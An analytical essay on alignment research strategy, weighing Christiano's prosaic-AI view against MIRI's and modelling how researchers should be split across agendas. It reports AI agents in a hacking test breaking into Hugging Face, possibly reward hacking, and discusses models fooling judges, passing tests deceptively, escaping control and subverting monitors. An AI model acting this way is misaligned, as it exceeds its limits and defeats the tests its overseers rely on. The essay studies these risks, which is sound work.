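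In 2018 Wiblin asked Christiano how his disagreement with MIRI might look fifty years later. Christiano gave a 50 to 60 per cent chance that his view would look clearly right compared with MIRI's, and perhaps 10 or 20 per cent that MIRI's would. That leaves a 20 to 40 per cent chance of neither view looking clearly right, and he thought both sides could easily turn out to be wrong about important things. He was claiming only that aligning prosaic AI was somewhat more likely than not to be possible. He also said his view was far closer to MIRI's than to that of almost anyone else in machine learning, where many people assumed that engineers would fix problems as they came up.

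### The value of finding out that it can't be done

Christiano's third reply was that a research programme could be worthwhile even if it failed, because people would then know that their safety depended on agreeing not to build prosaic AGI.

In 2019 he described a range of negative results that researchers might find, some much worse than others. At the mild end, no method works for arbitrarily powerful AI, but one works nearly all the time for the systems people want to build. He didn't consider that especially damning, and would have wanted to know how large the remaining gap was. At the other end, no method works, and any AI built by extending existing techniques kills everyone. He thought that sounded "pretty bad", but still hoped that people might decline to build such AI.

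His hope depended on being able to explain the result. Most developers don't want to destroy the world, so a clear argument that trial and error was bound to fail could change what they did, though a vague suspicion probably wouldn't. He said he would be nearly as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem turned out to be insoluble and nobody could ever argue this better than MIRI already had.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book is in effect a test of how persuasive the present case is. MIRI reports that several members of the US Congress have said the book influenced their thinking, but it doesn't yet know how much action will follow. MIRI's researchers already treat the negative result as known. Christiano wasn't surprised that they had trouble convincing people, because he wasn't convinced either.

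Counting on a negative result has two problems. The first is that failed research is ambiguous. If twenty methods fail, optimists can still say that the twenty-first will work, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong incentive to agree. The second is that the result might come too late, because the most persuasive evidence would be a powerful system that researchers had tried and failed to align, which could exist only after someone had built it.

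Partial success could even make the message harder to get across. Research that removes a model's obvious faults makes the model more pleasant to use and easier to sell, whether or not the research addresses the faults that would matter in a superintelligence.

### Does human text make alignment easier?

MIRI developed its objection before large language models existed, and these models gave optimists a new argument. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor suggest that the current paradigm "might be unusually safe". They argue that once a model has learned a great deal about human values from text, developers can train it relatively easily to act on them. In their contrasting example, a system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft might be extremely capable without ever having needed to understand what people care about.

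A language model can already explain reproductive success, human welfare, or what its developers want from it, so training only has to connect an existing concept to the model's behaviour. The post on selective breeding gives the example of a model that recognises when a distressed user has an irrational belief and gently tries to correct it. The analogy between evolution and training misses this advantage. As the post points out, human genes contain no representation of reproductive success, and people took thousands of years to come up with the concept. Evolution could hardly have made them want something their brains couldn't represent.

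However, a model can understand a value without holding it, just as a fraudster may understand honesty very well. A model that has only been pretrained can write convincingly as a saint or a murderer, since both appear in its training text. The post accepts this point, and adds that training models to be kind to distressed users often goes wrong because the models also learn to please those users and end up confirming their delusions.

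Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger objection in *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of their supplement. They grant that human concepts might become part of an AI's drives, and that some of these drives might survive as it became superintelligent. But they argue that most ways of caring about something human end badly for people, because "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". For instance, an AI that cared about smiling faces could find ways to produce them without any happy people.

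Christiano's 2018 interview contains a possible answer, which is that developers could aim for a system that is really helpful, lets people correct it and doesn't kill anyone, without giving it an exact and permanent idea of a good future. He found it easier to imagine a system keeping those properties in many different environments than one matching human values exactly. If he is right, the target is considerably wider than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They could reply that a system with other goals will also accept correction for as long as refusing would be risky, so developers would still have to tell the two kinds of system apart.

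The advantage MacAskill and Taylor suggest comes from pretraining, so it also depends on how developers train later models. The more of a system's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, on tasks such as programming, the more it may resemble the StarCraft player. Human text probably makes it easier to get good behaviour from models at today's level, but it gives much less assurance about what long training for success will do to them.

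### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people should stop debating the evolution analogy because they can now observe directly how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is much better than an analogy. Recent evidence supports both sides.

Developers have repeatedly found remedies for particular failures. In DeepMind's debate experiment, a model took much longer to learn to fool its judge when a critic was added. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers have reduced this with inoculation prompting, in which they explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of its general character. The failure was strange and few people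 predicted it, which supports the pessimists, but the remedy came from fairly ordinary research.

In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their developers certainly didn't want them to attack a real company.

The attack's implications for MIRI's argument depend on why the agents carried it out. If they wanted a better score, they were reward hacking, not pursuing a hidden aim unrelated to training. That would still be bad news, but it would differ from MIRI's hardest case, in which the objective is perfect, because these agents would have been pursuing a flawed one.

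When a company holds back a model because it fails internal safety tests, optimists and pessimists about aligning prosaic AI can both cite the result as evidence. Optimists can say that the tests caught the problem and the company acted on them, while pessimists can say that even a well-funded laboratory couldn't get its newest model to stay within limits it clearly wanted to impose.

Developers' own risk ratings are limited evidence of whether a model is aligned. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity that depends on how much damage a model could do, not on whether it would try to. A perfectly aligned model could therefore receive that rating, while a badly misaligned one might be too weak to qualify.

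### Why none of this settles the question

All these observations come from systems that people can still mostly check, and MIRI's objection is about systems that they can't. A test tells researchers something only if aligned and misaligned systems tend to get different results. Suppose a researcher thinks a system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned system would pass her test 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned one is clumsy and passes only half the time, a pass raises the probability that this system is aligned to

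0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) = 66 per cent

If a misaligned system understands what the test is for and passes 95 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 51 per cent, so she has learned almost nothing. Repeating the test helps only if the system's chance of slipping up is independent each time, and a system that has understood the test once will probably understand it again.

Good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence as systems become more capable, unless tests improve at least as fast. A superintelligence might also have opportunities that no earlier system had, such as a real chance to permanently escape human control. Researchers can simulate such an opportunity, but the simulation has to fool a system that is better than they are at spotting fakes.

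Recent failures don't settle the question in MIRI's favor either. Current models often fail in ways that people can see and correct. The attack on Hugging Face shows that today's training is inadequate, but better training may still be possible. Christiano never claimed that existing methods would be enough.

He said in 2019 that he would change his mind depending on whether AI systems began to act nicely in order to betray people later, despite modest efforts to prevent it, and on how well simple oversight coped as systems learned things their overseers didn't know. Evidence on both questions is now arriving, but it comes from systems still below the level where he and MIRI disagree most. MacAskill and Taylor note that the most promising defences use weaker AI systems, which people trust, to watch and train stronger ones. Whether those defences work will depend on how large the gap between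 the weaker and stronger systems becomes, and so partly on how fast AI improves.

### What to work on in each case

If alignment is easy, most research on it will have been unnecessary. But even a 50 per cent chance that everything will be fine only halves the expected value of the work, as Christiano and Wiblin agreed in 2018. In 2019 Christiano guessed that failures of alignment made the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation, and that thorough preparation might cut this to 5 per cent. An additional researcher who contributed a thousandth of that improvement would make the future better by one part in 20,000. Half of that would still be a very good reason to do the work. Researchers who suspect that alignment is easy can help most by checking whether simple methods keep working as models improve, because nobody should rely on those methods without knowing that they do.

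If the problem is **hard but solvable**, prosaic research matters most, but some kinds matter much more than others. Companies will fix the faults that users complain about, since they lose money if they don't. The neglected work concerns failures that ordinary testing would miss, and includes finding inputs that trigger rare behaviour, looking for goals inside a network, and supervising answers that no person can judge. Slowing the last steps towards superintelligence would also help by giving researchers time to finish.

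If prosaic AI cannot be aligned, technical researchers can at best demonstrate this clearly enough to persuade people who would rather not believe it, and work on how countries could verify a halt in development. In a milder case, alignment methods work up to some level of capability and then fail. Researchers would then need to find that level so that an agreement could set its limit below it.

Nobody knows which case is real, so experiments that would be informative in more than one are especially attractive. For example, one team could train a model to have a hidden aim, and a second team could try to find and remove it. If the second team usually succeeds, its methods may help align later systems. If it keeps failing on more capable models, even when it knows there is a hidden aim, that would be much better evidence for MIRI's view than the history of human evolution.

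## What share of alignment research the argument supports

Christiano's conclusion was about how a whole field should divide its effort, but most people who act on it are deciding what one person should do next. A subject may deserve most of a field's researchers and still be the wrong choice for the next researcher if enough people already work on it.

### The best split and the next hour

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and prosaic AI carries 70 per cent of the importance once probability and leverage are both counted. Suppose also that progress on each side grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model. If *x* people work on prosaic AI and *y* on everything else, the value of their work is

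0.7 × log *x* + 0.3 × log *y*

One more person adds an amount proportional to 0.7/*x* on prosaic AI and 0.3/*y* on the other side. As long as these amounts differ, the field gains by moving someone to the side where they would add more. The amounts are equal when *x* is 700 and *y* is 300, so in this model each side's best share of researchers equals its share of importance.

Suppose 950 people work on prosaic AI and 50 on everything else. The next person adds 0.7/950, or about 0.0007, by working on prosaic AI and 0.3/50, or 0.006, by working on something else. The second contribution is about eight times as large, even though prosaic AI should still have more than twice as many people as everything else combined.

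This advantage shrinks as people move, falling to about fourfold at 900 to 100 and 1.7-fold at 800 to 200, and disappearing at 700 to 300. Moving all 250 people would do as much good as enlarging the original field by 38 per cent without changing its proportions. The first 50 would provide slightly more than half of that gain.

### What the eightfold figure assumes

The example assumes that the two sides are equally tractable and that work on one doesn't help the other. The table starts from the same 95 to 5 split of the field and changes one assumption at a time.

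| Change to the example | Best split (prosaic to other) | Value of the next hour on the neglected side, compared with prosaic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 to 30 | 8.1 times |
| Neglected side half as tractable | 82 to 18 | 4.1 times |
| Prosaic AI carries 87% of the importance | 87 to 13 | 2.8 times |
| 10% of prosaic work transfers | 78 to 22 | 2.2 times |
| Progress grows with the square root | 84 to 16 | 1.9 times |
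| 30% of prosaic work transfers | 100 to 0 | 0.9 times |

"Half as tractable" means that doubling the number of people on the neglected side achieves half as much as it would on the prosaic side. The present split would be right if doubling achieved only about an eighth as much. Some of the 30 per cent belongs to kinds of AI that nobody has thought of and nobody can work on directly. The same row covers the case where that is half of it, because 15 per cent is then left for the neglected work people can do, and the advantage is again about fourfold.

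The most important factor is transfer, the fraction *t* of each prosaic researcher's work that is also useful when AGI is not prosaic. Including it changes the second term of the formula to 0.3 × log(*y* + *tx*). If *t* is 10 per cent, 950 prosaic researchers do as much for the other scenarios as 95 specialists would, so those scenarios are much less neglected than they appear. If *t* is about 26 per cent, the best split is 95 to 5, and if it is higher, the field already has too many specialists.

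Theory can also help with prosaic AI. If 30 per cent carries over in each direction, the next hour is worth about 1.1 times as much on the neglected side, which is too small a difference to favour either side. The formula also assumes that transferred work can replace specialised work, which it often can't. Even many experiments on how models fool their judges may contribute nothing to a theory of how a system could safely rewrite itself. Findings that carry over will help in the other scenarios anyway, so specialists are most useful for the problems that prosaic research doesn't address.

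Small changes in the assumptions can also combine to shrink the advantage. If the neglected side is half as tractable and 10 per cent of prosaic work transfers, the advantage falls to about 1.2. The calculation supports sending some of the next researchers to neglected work, but the factor of eight is not reliable enough to quote as an estimate.

### How the field divides

In 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, while DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had roughly five safety researchers. If we count the fellows as theorists and the others as prosaic researchers, the same weights of 70 and 30 make an additional hour of work worth about three times as much on prosaic AI as on theory. This classification is crude because MIRI had just added a machine-learning agenda, but the comparison shows that Christiano could argue that prosaic AI research was both important and neglected.

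The change was still small two years later, when Christiano told 80,000 Hours that each major machine-learning conference had a few papers aimed explicitly at getting AI to do what people want, up from "zero to one".

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the fullest recent count of alignment research by approach. It covers the year to the end of November 2025 and estimates the number of full-time researchers for many of the research programmes it lists.

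| Research programme | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by training on their outputs) | More than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
| Filters and monitors that run alongside a model | More than 100 |
| Control (getting safe work from models that may be misaligned) | 5–50 |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 |
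| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 |
| Agent foundations | No estimate |

These numbers can't be added together, because one person can appear under several programmes. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They acknowledge that they mostly captured work that is easy to write papers about, so they probably undercounted theory. After the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* came out, one research group complained that its entry linked to real papers but gave them invented titles, apparently written by a language model. The numbers are reliable enough to distinguish hundreds from tens, but not for much finer comparisons.

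A separate 2025 count of people at AI safety organisations lists about 620 in technical research, including eight in agent foundations, one in brain-like AGI and one in provably safe AI. Adding the ten at LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer designs, makes 20, or about 3 per cent. The count misses academics who do relevant work under another name. Still, both sources suggest that 95 to 5 is a reasonable estimate of the split between prosaic and non-prosaic research, at least if all these alternatives count as non-prosaic.

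The largest number in the table, for iterative alignment, doesn't necessarily reflect support for Christiano's argument, because companies need models that follow instructions whether or not anyone accepts it. Arb Research attributes this work to the teams that finish training models at most AI companies, and most of the industry pays for it. Arb's summary of the case for iterative alignment lists many hopeful assumptions, including that progress will be smooth, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that alignment is a superficial feature. Researchers who doubt these assumptions can still work on prosaic AI in one of the much smaller groups that plan for worse cases, such as control, which assumes that the model is trying to subvert its safeguards.

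### Agent foundations

Agent foundations researchers study what it means for any agent to be aligned, whatever it is made of. Arb Research describes a path that starts with understanding agents, moves to proofs of what is impossible or necessary, and ends with designs that stay safe when a system reflects on itself and changes.

One branch, which the researcher Abram Demski works on, studies how a system could modify itself and keep its goals. Ideally, a program about to replace itself with a better version would first prove that the new version's reasoning can be trusted. But a consistent logical system of the usual kind can't prove its own consistency, so it is hard for a program to prove that a successor at least as powerful as itself is reliable. A theory of self-modification therefore needs a weaker form of trust that is still strong enough to preserve the goals.

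This is a definite problem that people can work on today, which is the advocates' best answer to Christiano's first reason. But he also valued a known kind of system because it allows experiments, and the advocates have few experiments that could reveal their mistakes. Alex Altair, who works in the field, titled a 2025 essay "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science".

Their answer on transfer is much better, because a theorem about all agents applies to any system that meets its conditions, whether that system is a neural network, a brain-like learner or something nobody has invented. Researchers in a related programme, High-Actuation Spaces, worry that future AI will run on a different substrate, such as brain-like hardware, and that today's tools for reading and steering networks won't carry over to it. They therefore want to describe a system's goals in a way that doesn't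 depend on the substrate.

Agent foundations is hardest to defend if AGI comes early, because a theory with no finished design won't protect a company that builds AGI in two years. Someone who accepts MIRI's objection can reply that prosaic methods won't protect it either. Without that objection, the strongest argument for working on the theory is that AGI may come later and few people are preparing for that possibility.

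### Brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes studies how people come to care about one another. He starts from the premise that innate brain circuits partly produce social and moral instincts. If researchers could work out what those circuits do, they might build something similar into the reward that trains an AGI. He expects the AGI to use "a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning", as quoted by Arb Research. His *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent of this kind, with a planner, a value function and a world-model.

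Byrnes also has a concrete system to study, the human brain. Its circuits are harder to alter and test than a small network is to retrain, but it is a general intelligence that already exists, and some people are kind even when nobody is watching. Nobody has comparable evidence about a superhuman language model.

He can accept that known techniques will be part of AGI. His agent passes Christiano's black-box test, and his work on choosing rewards could help with any system trained by reinforcement learning. He has also argued for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. The disagreement is about which successor to today's methods people should prepare for. Someone who defines prosaic AI broadly could count his work as prosaic, which would make the field less diverse than a 95-to-5 split.

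Christiano's third reason would count against Byrnes if AGI came soon from language models, but in his favour if somebody suddenly found the missing algorithm, because only a handful of people would have prepared for it.

### Designs meant to be safe from the start

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building a powerful AI that isn't an agent. His Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and would track its own uncertainty. People could use it to do research, check the plans of less trustworthy agents, and eventually help design safer ones.

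Uncertainty matters most when it checks plans. Suppose three theories fit what is known about a proposed action, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Under the first two, the chance of serious harm is 0.1 per cent, and under the third it is 20 per cent. A system that trusted only the likeliest theory would report a risk of 0.1 per cent. One that considered all three would report

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.1 per cent

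and could block the action if people had set the limit at 1 per cent.

Guaranteed-Safe AI aims for a stricter version of this. An AI system would produce a program or plan with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a formal specification, given a model of the world. A "gatekeeper" would let through only actions with such a guarantee. The gatekeeper could work even if no one understood the mind of the AI that proposed the actions, but people would still have to write the specification and supply a good enough model of the world.

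Advocates of these designs can accept most of Christiano's first two reasons. They can start now with trained networks as components, and a gatekeeper could check any kind of agent. If AGI arrives early, they can hope to have a guardrail ready for existing agents long before they have a complete replacement. The difficulty is competition. Christiano wanted aligned systems to be nearly as efficient as the alternatives, and a company that sells agents may not accept a slower product that only gives advice. Someone could also turn a system that predicts well into an agent by attaching a planner to it.

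Not all three alternatives therefore reject Christiano's reasons. Agent foundations has the strongest case for doing work that prosaic research won't do by accident. The other two overlap more with prosaic research and lose less of their value if AGI is prosaic.

Shah and colleagues concentrate their own plan on safeguards that fit current training, but they also consider slower research bets worth investing in. These positions are consistent because a company about to deploy a system has to protect that system, while the field as a whole can prepare for several possible systems. A department at DeepMind could reasonably spend all its time on prosaic AI even if the best share for the field were 70 per cent.

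### Does alignment work speed up AI?

Prosaic research may also shorten the time left to solve alignment, an effect the calculation did not include. Methods that make today's models do what users want also make those models easier to sell. Higher sales attract investment, which brings AGI closer.

Learning from human preferences is the most important test case, because the method that trained simulated robots in 2017 later helped turn language models into products. Christiano defended his work on the method in early 2023, after leaving OpenAI. He had never considered it a full solution. He wanted to work on amplification and debate, which also learn from expensive human judgements, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought even the basic version was impractical. He hoped that making it work would interest people in its deeper problems and give them real failures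 to study.

He gave three replies to the charge of speeding up AI:

- Preference training was not very important to companies' income at the time, and imitating good answers worked nearly as well.
- Somebody else would have developed it once it mattered commercially.
- Holding it back would have hidden how capable models were, so progress would have come later but more abruptly. He expected most useful safety work to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, and preferred a gradual approach to that point.

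His "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including on early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

One critic thought this was far too low. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In an exchange with Christiano, the critic argued that preference training was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the product had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its free chat interface and two years of progress that the public hadn't noticed. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have been about as successful.

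Christiano and the critic disagreed more about timelines than about investment. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to preference training.

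The main dispute is over how much preference training was worth, and one badly documented chatbot can't settle it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, insulted and threatened some users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without preference training. The critic concluded that imitating examples alone didn't produce a chatbot that a company could sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since earlier models without preference training didn't repeat themselves as it did. Users had also learned to manipulate it through the web pages it searched.

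Companies now employ hundreds of people to work on the method, so it clearly matters to their income. This counts against Christiano's first reply but supports his second, because an industry with such a strong reason to use the method would probably have found it soon without him.

The number of people at technical AI safety organisations has grown by about 21 per cent a year. By a rough calculation, if that growth continues and AGI arrives four weeks sooner, the field would lose about 1.5 per cent of all the work it would otherwise have done before AGI. If AGI arrives 16 weeks sooner, the loss would be about 6 per cent. To make up for that, preference training would have to make the field's other work a few per cent more productive. It probably has, since researchers could not have tested debate and similar methods on language models before preference training worked.

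However, the calculation covers only research time. Governments lose the same weeks and don't get better tools in return. The critic worried most about ChatGPT drawing large companies into the race, because they might be less careful and make regulation harder. But ChatGPT also alerted the public to what AI could do, and Christiano thought an earlier alert might even be good. Neither could measure these effects, which may well be larger than the effect on research.

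The alternatives could also speed up AI development. A real theory of intelligence might be the idea developers are missing, and research on how the brain works could help them build an artificial one. Byrnes's focus on social instincts, rather than on how the brain learns, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Scientist AI is meant to accelerate science, which includes AI research. Prosaic methods reach products sooner, but a fundamental discovery could save developers years of work rather than weeks.

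The charge is strongest against work that improves products but teaches researchers little about dangerous failures. Christiano agreed that improving preference training isn't automatically alignment research. He favoured work on tasks where people can't judge the answers, on failures too rare to show up in ordinary training data, and on cases where a model seems to know what people want but does something else. Companies tend to neglect most of this work, so it adds more to safety for each week that might be lost by doing it.

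### Who should do which work

The calculations so far treat researchers as interchangeable, but someone who can train large models quickly may be bad at mathematical logic. Economists say a person has a **comparative advantage** in the jobs where their ability compares best with other people's.

Suppose an additional hour of work is worth twice as much in agent foundations as in experiments on language models. An engineer who is five times as productive at experiments as at theory should still run experiments, while a mathematician who would be equally good at both should choose theory. The field can move towards a better split even if only people like the mathematician switch.

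Christiano thought people who were unsure between his view and MIRI's should choose their work by comparative advantage. Suppose someone gives each view an even chance, and prosaic work is worth three units and theory one if Christiano is right, or the reverse if MIRI is right. Both kinds of work then have an expected value of two, so even a modest difference in ability would settle the choice. Another year of arguing about which view is right might change the odds by only a few points.

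In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that how people and institutions behave would probably affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance. But he thought research was much easier to increase. Ten per cent more of it would be "incredibly cheap", while a similarly large change in behaviour would be an epic project. People who are better suited to changing behaviour than to research, such as good diplomats, should probably still work on it.

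A field can also stay lopsided because researchers follow their comparative advantage. Companies and universities train thousands of machine-learning engineers, who will usually find that they are better at prosaic work. Hardly anyone learns agent foundations or the neuroscience of social instincts without setting out to, and a programme with five people can't supervise fifty newcomers. Funders who want more research in neglected areas therefore have to pay for training and supervision several years before they can expect results. They should start with a few dozen people, who would provide much of the possible gain, and see what those people produce before paying for hundreds more.
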